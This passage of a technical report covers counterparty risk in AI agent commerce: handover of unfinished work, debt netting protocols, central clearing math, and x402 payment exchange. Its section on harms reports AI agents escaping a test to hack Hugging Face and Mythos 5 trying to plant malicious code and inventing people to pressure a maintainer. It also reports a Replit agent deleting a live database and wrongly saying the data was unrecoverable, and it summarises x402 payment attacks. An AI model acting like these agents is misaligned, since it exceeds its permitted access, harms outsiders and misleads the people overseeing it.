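Paying on completion almost removes the buyer's exposure, but the worker may then do up to $900 of work before being paid. If the buyer pays as the work proceeds, a hub that guarantees completion could lose $1,050, even if the substitute charges nothing extra for urgency.

Someone has to inspect the unfinished work to determine which row applies. The substitute is a poor judge because it earns $1,650 if it declares the earlier work useless and $750 if it accepts all of it. The hub would do better to pay a separate agent that cannot bid for the job to inspect the work, and then ask for fixed prices to finish it. The substitute may also fail, so the price of one replacement can understate the loss. In the *AgentBaton* experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost a third of its tasks even without a handover.

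### The surety's options

Construction has a guarantee for half-finished work called a performance bond, in which a surety, usually an insurance company, promises that the contractor will complete the project. The American Institute of Architects' standard form, A312, gives the surety several options when the contractor defaults. The surety can help the contractor finish, often with a loan, or take over the project and hire builders itself. It can also collect bids, present the owner with a new contractor and cover the extra cost. Or it can pay the owner, unless it disputes that it owes anything.

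The owner must put the unpaid part of the original price towards completion, which in the example is the $600 left after the buyer has paid $900. The form limits the surety's liability to the amount of the bond, unless the surety takes over the work itself. Sureties also usually require the contractor to reimburse their spending.

A surety taking over a failed builder's project is a closer precedent for agents than the auction of Lehman's swaps. The surety has to find out whether the existing work is sound before anyone can price the rest, whereas the bidders for Lehman's swaps took on contracts that had not changed since the day Lehman failed.

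If a deployer has merely run out of money for its model bills, a hub could avoid a handover by paying them and letting the same agent finish. That would not have helped anyone using Fable 5, which was not for sale. If the hub takes over the work, it must hire a substitute and answer for the result, with no obvious limit on the cost. Finding a new supplier to contract with the buyer is safer for the hub, which then pays only the difference in price. If the deadline has passed or nobody else can do the work, the remaining option is to pay the buyer.

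A surety can spend weeks investigating before it chooses. A $1,500 job is too small to cover the cost of such an investigation, and may be due the same afternoon. For small jobs, the hub would have to make the choice in advance, in its rules. It could require each deployer to name a backup, set a deadline for the backup to finish, and pay a fixed sum if the backup misses it.

### When a substitute cannot take over

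A job's working state may include the buyer's confidential records and the failed firm's own methods, and the natural substitute may compete with either of them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could vouch for an agent's progress without revealing the underlying data. This would reassure a buyer but give a successor nothing to build on. Even a willing deployer cannot hand over some of the context. Part of the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol writes while it works is hidden, for example, so Li, Jiang and colleagues could pass on only its visible text and actions. If confidentiality prevents any transfer, the substitute starts from nothing and the last row of the table applies.

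Arranging permissions for the successor delays the transfer. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues recommend access that lasts only as long as the task and, where appropriate, needs a human's approval. The successor needs its own access, because copying the old credentials would undo the earlier step of revoking them and might bring back an approval that the first agent had already used. A job that stops on Friday evening may wait until Monday if the only manager who can approve access has gone home, even when capable agents are available.

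A list of backups also helps little if they all run on the model that has become unavailable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model and went down together. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services lost it too. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* points customers to a fallback feature, which lets them name other models to use when the first is unavailable. A hub would also have to record which model each backup depends on, and it should require at least one backup that runs on a different developer's model. Opus 4.8 was available in June only because the order named two models and not the whole company.

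Even a sound backup may have no spare capacity. When a model becomes unavailable, every deployer that relied on it looks for a replacement at the same time, including firms that had promised to take over other people's jobs. If too few of those firms can take on the work, the hub has to use the surety's last option and pay many buyers at once.

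## Netting payments among agents: the Cycles protocol and x402 batch settlement

Money debts are easier to transfer than half-finished work, and they can also cancel each other out. Suppose the agents of three firms, A, B and C, buy from one another on credit. At the end of the week, A owes B $100, B owes C $80 and C owes A $70. Paying every bill takes $250 in transfers, but on net A owes only $30, while B is owed $20 and C is owed $10.

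The firms could cancel $70 from each debt in the circle. This would leave A owing B $30 and B owing C $10, a total of $40, and nobody would have a new counterparty. Alternatively, they could novate all three debts to a hub and net them there. A would then pay the hub $30, and the hub would pay B $20 and C $10.

A needs the same $30 in cash either way, because B can pay C with the money it gets from A. The two cases differ in who loses if A fails. The table covers the case where A pays nothing, nobody holds collateral from it, and B and C stay solvent.

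| Arrangement | Debts left | Who loses if A pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No netting | A owes B $100, B owes C $80, C owes A $70 | B loses up to $100 |
| Loop cancellation | A owes B $30, B owes C $10 | B loses $30 |
| Novation to a hub | A owes the hub $30, the hub owes B $20 and C $10 | The hub loses $30 |

After loop cancellation, B still owes C $10, so C is safe unless B fails too. The hub must pay both B and C in full, and would normally cover its loss from A's margin. If the hub had no money, it could pay neither, so B would lose $20 and C $10, even though C never gave A any credit.

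### Finding and cancelling loops

The loop among three firms is easy to spot, but finding loops among thousands takes an algorithm, because loops overlap and cancelling one may use up a debt that is part of a larger one. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (Fleischman and Buchman, 2026) describes a system for this, the Cycles Protocol, from a company of the same name.

Firms submit what they owe, and both the debtor and the creditor sign each debt, which keeps out disputed or invented invoices. The algorithm then cancels as much debt in total as it can. It cannot cancel more of a debt than is owed, and each firm's claims and debts must fall by the same amount. In the example, each firm has one debt and one claim, so the algorithm must cancel the same amount from all three debts. It can cancel at most $70 from each, because the smallest debt, C's, is $70.

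The cancellation happens in a single step on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties maintain jointly, so either every debt in the loop falls or none does. Otherwise, C might release B from $70 and still owe A the full amount. Fleischman and Buchman plan to use cryptographic proofs and secure hardware to check the sums without publishing who owes whom.

Cycles takes on no credit risk because it never becomes a party to any debt. It collects no margin, has no default fund, and guarantees nothing. If A fails the next day, B still has a claim on A, the firm it chose to trust, but the claim is smaller.

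Cancelling loops leaves chains behind, such as A's debt to B and B's to C. Cycles can shorten these too if someone supplies money. If a lender advances A $10, A can pay B and B can pay C, so $10 of cash discharges $20 of debt. That leaves $20 of the original debts, the same amount as a hub would have left after spending $10 from a fund. When Fleischman and Buchman compared Cycles with novation on real debts between Slovenian firms, novation cleared more without outside money, but Cycles soon caught up as they added some. The lender now has a $10 claim on A, however, and bears the credit risk on it, while the protocol still bears none.

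### Netting without moving the risk

Fleischman and Buchman accept that novation gives the best netting, but object that clearing houses demand expensive collateral and that most firms can reach them only through a member. They would leave margin and default management to clearing houses, and run Cycles beforehand to reduce the payments that members have to make.

Aronoff, Townsend and Virza (2026), in *TradeMech*, also accept that novation nets as much as possible, but they object to the transfer of risk itself, as they did in their paper on repos. They object similarly to compression, a service that cancels redundant derivatives contracts. In the example, compression could remove B from the chain by having A owe $10 directly to C and $20 to B. C would then depend on A without having agreed to. Fleischman and Buchman point out that compression changes counterparties when it shortens a chain,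 but not when it only cancels loops.

TradeMech extends their repo design to other markets, such as bonds and derivatives. Every party that owes something on balance must lock it in escrow before any money or securities change hands. With the three firms, A would lock $30, of which B would receive $20 and C $10, as with a hub. If A locks nothing, its $30 debt to B reverts to an ordinary debt between the two, and B must pay C $10 from its own funds. B therefore bears the same loss as under loop cancellation.

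This works well for parties that can judge one another, as bond dealers can. It would help less if B's agent had met A's agent only seconds before selling to it, because B would keep a risk it had little basis for choosing. For money debts, a hub can calculate its exposure exactly and take collateral for it, so paying a hub to bear the risk may be better.

### When one party becomes insolvent

Cancelling a loop leaves B and C no worse off, but it can hurt A's other creditors. Suppose A has no assets except C's $70 debt, and also owes $100 to a bank, D. If A fails before any cancellation, its liquidator collects the $70 from C and divides it equally between B and D, so each loses $65. If the firms cancel the loop the day before A fails, the liquidator collects nothing, so B loses only $30 and D loses its entire $100.

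D has good reason to challenge the cancellation, and the law may support D. Insolvency rules commonly allow set-off only between mutual debts, meaning debts that the same two parties owe each other. A owes B and is owed by C, so it has no mutual debts to set off. The airlines' clearing scheme in the British Eagle case failed because of this problem. Novation solves it by making the hub the other party to both debts, so that A owes the hub and the hub owes A.

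The hub still needs the law to treat those two positions as a single balance after A defaults. Otherwise, A's liquidator can demand the $70 that the hub owes A, while the hub has to claim the $100 that A owes it as a creditor alongside D. The hub would then lose $65 instead of $30, so margin based on the net amount would cover less than half of the loss.

Cycles addresses the problem with what Fleischman and Buchman call a cover contract, in which every participant agrees in advance to the cancellations and accepts them as final. Cancelling in one step also helps, because it leaves no gap between the firms' agreement to cancel and the cancellation itself. But D has not signed the contract and so is not bound by it. Many countries also let a liquidator undo some transactions made shortly before a firm fails. A UK clearing house can rely on a statute, but anyone building a new hub or protocol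 for agents would have to check the insolvency law of every country where the agents' deployers are incorporated.

It would also have to identify those deployers. Two subsidiaries of one company are separate parties in law, so a debt one owes generally cannot offset a claim the other holds. Deployers are hard to identify when their agents pay from unnamed wallets, and a liquidator will require proof that two wallets belonged to the same firm.

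### How much debt runs in loops

Slovenia has offset debts between ordinary companies for about three decades, using a national system that runs once a month. Fleischman and Buchman analysed 111 of these rounds, from May 2016 to March 2025. In the first round, 23,895 firms submitted debts of about €381 million, and the system cancelled €25.6 million, or 6.7%. In the example of A, B and C, loop cancellation removes 84% of the debt because there are only three firms and they all owe one another similar amounts. A real economy has many more chains of debt that end with someone who owes nothing back.

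Even the 6.7% depended heavily on a few firms that finance other companies' invoices. These firms owe money to many companies in the Slovenian network and are owed money by many others, so they join chains of debt into loops. Fleischman and Buchman identified them by their round-number debts, removed them from the data and ran the algorithm again. For May 2016, the amount cancelled fell from €25.6 million to €13.4 million. Across all rounds, these firms had about 13% of the debt, but removing them cut cancellations by an average of 55.5%.

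The Slovenian system provides by far the best evidence of what loop cancellation achieves outside finance, although it is a different system from Cycles and its results partly reflect which firms choose to take part. It suggests that a network of agents would not have many loops to cancel until it included some firms that both buy and sell on a large scale, such as brokers of computing time.

### x402's vouchers

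The payment protocol x402 normally makes a separate blockchain transfer for each purchase, which is expensive when the purchase costs a cent. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) announced a cheaper method for agents that buy repeatedly from the same seller. Suppose a research agent expects to send 1,000 queries to a weather service at one cent each. It deposits $10 in an escrow contract. With its first query it signs a voucher for $0.01, with its second a voucher for $0.02, and so on. Each voucher gives the running total, so the service needs to keep only the latest. The service checks each signature and answers without waiting for the blockchain.

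After the last query, the service redeems a single voucher for $10. If the agent stops after 600 queries, the service claims $6 and the other $4 goes back to the buyer. A service with many customers can claim from all of them in one transaction.

The deposit protects the seller only if the seller claims what it has earned before the buyer's withdrawal takes effect. According to x402's *Batch Settlement* documentation, there is a delay after the buyer starts a withdrawal, which is one day in the sample code. The seller must also store its vouchers somewhere that survives a crash, or it may be unable to prove what the buyer owes.

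Whiteside and colleagues call the voucher a cumulative "I owe you", but the money behind it is already in escrow. They also describe batch settlement as compressing many payments into one transaction. It adds payments together without offsetting any of them, which reduces the number of transfers but not the total amount. For example, 1,000 payments totaling $10 become one transfer of $10.

Each channel also carries payments in only one direction. If the weather service buys $6 of reports from the research agent's deployer, it has to open a second channel with its own deposit. The two then pay $10 and $6 in full, although a single payment of $4 would have settled both debts.

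### What prepayment leaves to net

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, has a service called Gateway that does offset payments in both directions. Gateway collects signed payments, works out the net change in each participant's balance and applies all the changes in one transaction, according to Circle's *How batched settlement works*. In the example, A's balance would fall by $30, while B's would rise by $20 and C's by $10.

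But Gateway locks the full amount of each payment as soon as the seller submits it. A must have deposited $100, B $80 and C $70, so covering net payments of $30 takes $250 in deposits. B cannot use A's $100 to pay C until the batch settles. Netting saves transaction fees, which matters for payments of a fraction of a cent. The deposits have already removed everyone's exposure, so netting does not reduce it, and B still gets its $100 if A fails after authorising the payment.

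This safety requires agents to leave money idle. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which agents share a pooled reserve instead of each filling its own wallet. In simulations, this cut idle money by 52% to 77%. Most of the reduction came from pooling, since agents rarely all need their money at once. Settling payments between account holders internally contributed less. The design also makes agents creditors of the bank, which brings back the risk that prepayment had removed. The paper cites Aave, a crypto lending market that had lent out almost all of its USDC in April 2026, leaving lenders with $1.89 billion there unable to withdraw for four days.

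For netting to reduce exposures, agents would have to buy on credit. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a deferred scheme in which an agent commits immediately to paying but the money moves later, for example at the end of the day. This would leave debts outstanding until settlement. Tripathi and Agrawal's *Decentralized Multilateral Netting Engine for High Frequency Autonomous-Agent Transactions* (2026) proposes a way to net such debts, in which agents would publish signed IOUs, software would search them for loops, and an outside payment system would settle the remaining balances. The paper describes a design and reports no measured savings.

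### How often agents pay each other back

Credit would not be enough for netting if agents' payments all ran in the same direction, and at present most of them do. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026. Reciprocity was 0.025, on a scale where 1 means that every payer also receives payments from those it pays and 0 means that this happens no more often than by chance. The network also had very few groups of addresses within which money could leave an address and later return to it, as any loop requires. Most of the network consisted of stars, in which many payers pay one recipient.

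These figures describe addresses, so they miss a firm that buys from one wallet and sells through another. They also include a lot of traffic that was not trade. Ling and colleagues found that 85% of the payments were fictitious or stayed within a group of linked addresses. The most complete loops were among the fictitious payments, where four groups of addresses passed $779,489 around closed circuits. A hub that advertised the share of payments it had netted would report its highest figures on traffic like this.

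More recently, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, or about $39,000 a day, and the median was one cent. Because they count a firm that both buys and sells as two separate participants, the data can't be used to estimate how many debts would offset, but even perfect netting of $39,000 a day would save very little.

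Agents registered on Ethereum also seem to deal mainly with parties other than registered agents. *AgentValve* (2026) found that fewer than 8% of a set of about 458,000 transactions by these agents' owners were with another agent owner.

Most agents that make payments today are buying data and software services, and buying from the same seller does not create debts between the buyers. Such debts could arise if large numbers of agents began to hire each other and pay afterwards. Until then, loop cancellation has few loops to cancel, and prepaid channels suit the payments agents already make.

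### When a hub takes only some of the debts

Where debts do offset, a hub that clears only some of them can increase exposures. Duffie and Zhu (2009; final version 2011) showed this for derivatives dealers in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* In their example, as retold by Snyder (2009) for Stanford's business school, dealer B owes dealer A $100 million on credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, and A owes B $150 million on interest rate swaps. If either dealer failed, the two debts would offset, so B could lose at most $50 million. If a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps, B owes the $100 million to the clearing house and can no longer set it against A's debt. B's maximum loss to A then rises to $150 million.

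Clearing also has a benefit, because each dealer can net its credit default swaps with all the other dealers at once. Duffie and Zhu's model compares the two effects for N dealers that trade K equally risky classes of contract. The net amount one dealer owes another in each class is independent of all the others and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so either dealer is equally likely to owe the other. A dealer is exposed only when the balance is in its favour, and for a normal balance with mean zero and standard deviation s, that exposure averages s/√(2π).

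Without clearing, each dealer nets K classes with each of N − 1 others. The balance with each has a standard deviation of σ√K, so the dealer's average total exposure is

(N − 1) × σ√K / √(2π).

If one class moves to a clearing house, K − 1 classes remain with each dealer, and the cleared class becomes a single balance that combines N − 1 positions. The average is then

[(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)] × σ / √(2π).

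The two are equal when √K − √(K − 1) = 1/√(N − 1). Because √K − √(K − 1) is the reciprocal of √K + √(K − 1), that sum must then equal √(N − 1). Adding the two equations gives 2√K = N/√(N − 1), and squaring gives K = N²/(4(N − 1)). Clearing one class therefore lowers average exposure only if

K < N²/(4(N − 1)).

At least seven dealers must take part if there are two classes, and at least 15 if there are four. Duffie and Zhu leave out collateral and the chance that one failure causes another, and they say the model is too simple to give reliable magnitudes.

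The rule assumes that either party could end up owing the other, so it does not describe most x402 payments. A buyer of weather data, for example, does not normally become the weather service's creditor. The rule matters for agents only where the debts left outside the hub were already offsetting the debts that go into it. Suppose a cloud company owes a data company $150 for data, and the data company owes it $100 for computing. If a hub takes only the computing bills, the data company's exposure rises from $50 to $150, as B's did. If the cloud company pays for its data in advance, there is no $150 debt, and moving the computing bills to the hub does not increase the data company's exposure.

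The shape of the network also matters. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, extended the model to networks in which a few participants have most of the connections. In large networks of one such kind, clearing a single class always raised average exposure. A participant with only one trading partner has nobody else to net with, so clearing can only reduce the offset it already had. Agents' payments look somewhat similar. Ling and colleagues found that 95% of payers on the Solana blockchain sent at least 90% of their x402 payments to a single recipient.

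A hub can avoid most of the problem by accepting every dollar debt between its members, whatever the dollars are paying for. This leaves a single class of debt (K = 1), so clearing always improves netting among three or more members. Debts that one side must pay in work would stay outside the hub, like other exposures that cannot be offset. Splitting the dollar debts between competing hubs would lose some of this benefit, since Duffie and Zhu found that a second clearing house for the same class is never efficient.

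If agents ended up with two hubs anyway, loop cancellation could recover some of the netting lost by splitting debts between them. In Fleischman and Buchman's example, trader A owes $100 to one clearing house, which owes $100 to trader B, while B owes $100 to a second clearing house, which owes $100 to A. Neither clearing house can net these debts alone, because each has only half of the loop. Cycles would cancel all four debts at once, so the two traders would not need to find $200 in cash between them.

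## Harm done by agents: exposures that cannot be offset

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not hired these agents or sold them anything, so the attack did not arise from any debt that a hub could have netted. Payment also cannot undo some of the damage.

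### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and the attack was an attempt to get the answers from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had a correct answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The attack did not raise their scores.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. The agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

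Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a postmortem from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Staff had trouble telling harmful code from harmless pieces of the agents' test, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure of.

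OpenAI also had to investigate, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for this probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The company paused some of its training, and new safeguards increase the computing needed for parts of that training by about 20%, though it says it did not adopt them specifically because of Hugging Face. OpenAI spent all this on its own systems, while Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild theirs.

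### A software maintainer and a deleted database

Later that month, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

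Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A hub could not rely on agents to declare the harm they might do, because an agent may correctly say that an action would harm someone and still take it.

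In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. The agent then told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit responded by automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

### When one of the debts is a piece of work

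In the earlier netting example, A owes B $100, B owes C $80 and C owes A $70, and a hub can settle all three debts with $30 from A. Suppose B owes C a working patch for its online shop instead of the $80. The remaining money debts total $170 and no longer form a loop, so loop cancellation can't reduce them. A hub can still set the $70 that C owes A against the $100 that A owes B. That leaves $100 owed to B, $30 from A and $70 from C.

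C pays its $70 and still needs the patch. If an attacker exploits the flaw before B delivers, C might lose $5,000 in sales. That figure depends on C's business and is unrelated to the size of the three debts.

### Why some exposures do not offset

The patch cannot be offset because it is work specific to one user. Even if C owed B a translation, the two jobs would not cancel, because each firm would still need the work it had ordered. But two firms that owe each other 100 hours of identical computing can cancel both debts, and a hub could treat those hours much like money.

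Returning disclosed data does not undo the disclosure. Suppose a clinic's agent uses x402 to pay for a search of a medical database and includes a patient's name in the payment request. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) points out that both the seller and the company that processes the payment receive this text before any money moves, and that typically neither has an agreement with the buyer about personal data. Once either has copied the name, the clinic cannot make it private again. If the seller's agent then leaked one of its own customers' names to the clinic, the two leaks would not cancel out, because each would harm a different person. Credentials are an exception because their owner can make them worthless. Hugging Face could do this with its stolen credentials but not with the code in its four private repositories.

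Other acts are irreversible because they destroy something. An agent clearing space on a laboratory's computers might delete the only copy of ten years of measurements. The same command would do little harm if the laboratory had a backup, so a hub cannot classify a deletion from the command alone. It cannot rely on the agent's account either, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would let a bond cover a deletion if a snapshot exists and the remaining loss has a limit. It excludes leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects, and would require explicit approval before an agent does anything that risks them.

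Harm to outsiders cannot be offset because the debt runs in only one direction. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted owed AISI nothing. Outsiders have no account at a hub and have not agreed to its rules, so the hub cannot impose a settlement on them. They may not know whom to claim against. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in and reported it to law enforcement five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Sometimes the people running an agent do not know that it can reach outsiders. Anthropic has reported four incidents in cybersecurity tests where a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access.

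Some damage has no agreed price. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million was the cost of the project Delangue wanted, not an estimate of the damage. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test, in which case, The Next Web suggests, OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund. A hub would have had no agreed debt to record, since the amount could have been nothing, $100 million or something in between.

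### Turning harm into a sum of money

A good objection to treating these exposures as impossible to offset is that any harm becomes a money claim once a court, a contract or an insurer fixes a sum, and a hub can net money claims. Suppose B never delivers the patch, and its contract with C sets damages at $80. B then owes C $80, which closes the loop again. If a court instead awards C the $5,000 it lost, the hub can net that too. The table shows what each firm would pay or receive through the hub if all of them can pay.

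| What B owes C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, as in the original example | Pays $30 | Receives $20 | Receives $10 |
| A working patch | Pays $30 | Receives $100 | Pays $70 and waits for the patch |
| $80 in agreed damages | Pays $30 | Receives $20 | Receives $10, with no patch |
| $5,000 awarded by a court | Pays $30 | Pays $4,900 | Receives $4,930, with no patch |

The last two rows assume the hub has not yet settled the other debts. If B received its $100 before the court rules, nothing is left to set against C's award.

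Compensation can still pay for repairs and lost sales, and the prospect of paying it gives deployers a reason to be careful. Netting can help even when B is bankrupt, if it is enforceable under insolvency law. C keeps the $70 it owed, and the hub can pass on A's $30, so C recovers $100 of its $5,000. If B has no other assets or collateral, C loses the remaining $4,900, or the hub does if it guaranteed the award. Netting recovers so little because C's loss is much larger than the ordinary debts between the firms, as it often would be when an agent does serious damage.

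A contract may also cap compensation far below the loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer paying $1,000 a month could claim at most $12,000 for a database that costs $200,000 to rebuild. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund after the deletion, but only out of goodwill.

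Hua and colleagues propose that an agent's provider put money in escrow and fix payouts in advance for breaches that software can verify from the agent's records. For example, a provider might promise to pay 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency) if its email assistant writes to anyone outside an approved list. The payout doesn't depend on the damage, so the provider would pay the same whether the email contained a lunch menu or a list of patients. The provider also pays at most once per session for each promise, so 500 stray emails in one session would cost it no more than one.

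Fixing the payout also does not settle whether a breach happened. On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Changing the agents' software to keep clearer records raised the detection rate to 79.8%, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%.

Outsiders have no contract that fixes what they are owed, so they need a settlement, a court or an insurer to set the amount. Delangue had not sued when he made his request. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability and legal discovery among the unresolved questions about autonomous agents. Discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's records, matters because the company that ran the agents may hold much of the evidence against itself.

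Even full payment would not restore the clinic patient's privacy or the laboratory's lost measurements. The objection is right that a hub can eventually offset a claim for almost any harm, but the claim enters the hub's books only after the damage has occurred and someone has agreed or ruled on the amount. Until then, the hub has no amount to net and no sound basis for setting margin.

### How a small balance can mislead

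Suppose a hub clears $10 million of agents' debts a day and nets them to $400,000, cutting the amount its members owe by 96%. One member, a software maintenance firm, buys about as much as it sells, so its balance is close to zero and it posts almost no margin. But the firm's agents hold the passwords to 50 customers' databases. If a faulty update wipes all 50 databases and each costs $200,000 to rebuild, the loss is $10 million, as much as the hub clears in a day.

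The three incidents would have been just as hard to see in a hub's accounts. The OpenAI and AISI agents were taking tests and had no trading partners, so even a hub that cleared every payment between agents would have recorded no exposure to them. In the Replit incident, the hub might have recorded Lemkin's subscription, but not the value of his database.

Netting does not create these exposures, but a low balance could increase them if customers treat it as a measure of total risk. They might give the maintenance firm access to more systems because the hub's report makes the firm look safe. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why access deserves more attention than price. Once an agent holds a customer's code, credentials or data, a failure can damage or disclose assets worth far more than the agent's fee, and the total loss is difficult to limit in advance. For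 clarity, even the paper's own proposal for pricing agents' risks covers only monetary assets.

A hub could publish other facts beside each member's balance, such as how many customers' systems the member's agents can change, whether those systems have tested backups, whether the agents handle personal records, and how much insurance covers damage to outsiders. The hub should keep these entries separate, because adding a number of patient records to a dollar amount would produce a meaningless total.

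It could also limit what agents can reach, which would do more good against this kind of harm than collecting margin. Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details from x402 requests before the agent sends them. On 2,000 invented requests, it caught about five in six of them and almost always took less than six milliseconds. Monitoring could also have helped at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not the tests from which the agents escaped.

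## Paying for work on delivery: A402 and RAILS

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, at the end of the banking day. Several banks had agreed to sell it German marks for US dollars and had already paid the marks in Frankfurt. It was still morning in New York, where Herstatt was due to pay the dollars. Herstatt's New York bank stopped all payments from its account, so the other banks never received the dollars.

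A bank that had paid 2.5 million marks for $1 million could lose the whole $1 million, even if exchange rates had not moved. Bankers still call this Herstatt risk. Banks set up CLS to remove it, and CLS has settled currency trades in matched pairs since 2002. Both banks pay into CLS's accounts at central banks during a few hours when all the relevant payment systems are open, and CLS credits both amounts on its own books at the same moment. If one bank does not pay, CLS returns the other's money.

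CLS does not become the counterparty to a trade or guarantee that the trade will happen. A bank that gets its marks back must find someone else to sell it dollars. If the dollar has risen by 1% in the meantime, the bank pays about $10,000 more, far less than the $1 million it could have lost. Escrow gives an agent that buys work the same limited protection. If the seller doesn't deliver, the agent gets its money back but still needs the work.

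### Why two strangers need a third party

An agent that buys an answer from an unknown service has the same problem as Herstatt's counterparties. Whichever side goes first, by paying or by answering, may get nothing in return. Pagnia and Gärtner proved in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999) that no exchange of messages between the two can protect both sides from this risk.

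At the start of an exchange, neither party can obtain what it wants, and at the end both can. Messages arrive one at a time, so some message must give one party everything it needs while the other still lacks something, and the party that is ahead can then stop. The formal proof shows that a perfectly fair protocol would also let two computers reach agreement when either might crash and messages might take any length of time. Computer scientists had already shown that such agreement is impossible.

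The result still allows exchanges that are nearly fair. An agent that buys 1,000 weather reports and pays a cent for each as it arrives can lose only a cent at a time. Paying piece by piece works less well for a software patch, because half a patch may be worth nothing.

If both items are tokens on the same blockchain, the third party can be a program on that blockchain instead of an institution like CLS, and it can swap them in one transaction. But an AI service's answer is not on the blockchain, so the program cannot check whether the seller has delivered it.

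### One x402 payment, step by step

Suppose an agent uses x402 to buy a $2 report on a company. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller, handles the payment.

| Step | What happens | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller's server answers the agent's request with a price and payment details | Nobody |
| 2 | The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats its request | The buyer, if someone misuses the authorization |
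| 3 | The facilitator checks the signature and the buyer's balance | The buyer, as before, since no money has moved |
| 4 | The seller prepares the report | The seller, for the cost of preparing it |
| 5 | The facilitator sends the payment to the blockchain, which confirms it | The buyer, for $2 |
| 6 | The seller sends the report | The buyer, if the report is bad |

The seller can change who bears the risk by changing the order of the steps. If it sends the report straight after step 3, it could lose the full $2, because the buyer may have spent the same balance elsewhere before the payment goes through. If it insists on payment before starting work, the buyer bears all the risk. Waiting for the payment to be confirmed takes about 13 seconds on Solana and 13 minutes on Ethereum, according to *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A seller of instant data therefore has good reason to deliver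 early and accept some losses.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026) measured some of these losses in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*. They ran more than 25,000 payment requests on test networks and checked their findings on four live services. When sellers delivered before settlement, up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid, even with an honest facilitator. In one live test, a single payment unlocked the same content 248 times. On a test network, an outsider used up a buyer's authorization before the facilitator could, so the buyer paid but the server still refused the request. A carefully written listing also steered agents towards a bad seller, which received 71.8% of their choices.

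A second group, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), examined x402's official software kits and a commercial service built on the protocol in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. They found that the buyer's signature fixes the amount and the payee but not the item, so it can be used for a different item at the same price. In the worst cases, every attempt to get an item without proper payment succeeded. Some of the flaws are in x402's specification and affect every seller that follows it. Others come from a particular software kit or a seller's own settings.

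They also proved that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest customers and cap what the seller loses to hostile ones. Many AI models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so a hostile customer can send requests that make the model reason at length and then answer briefly.

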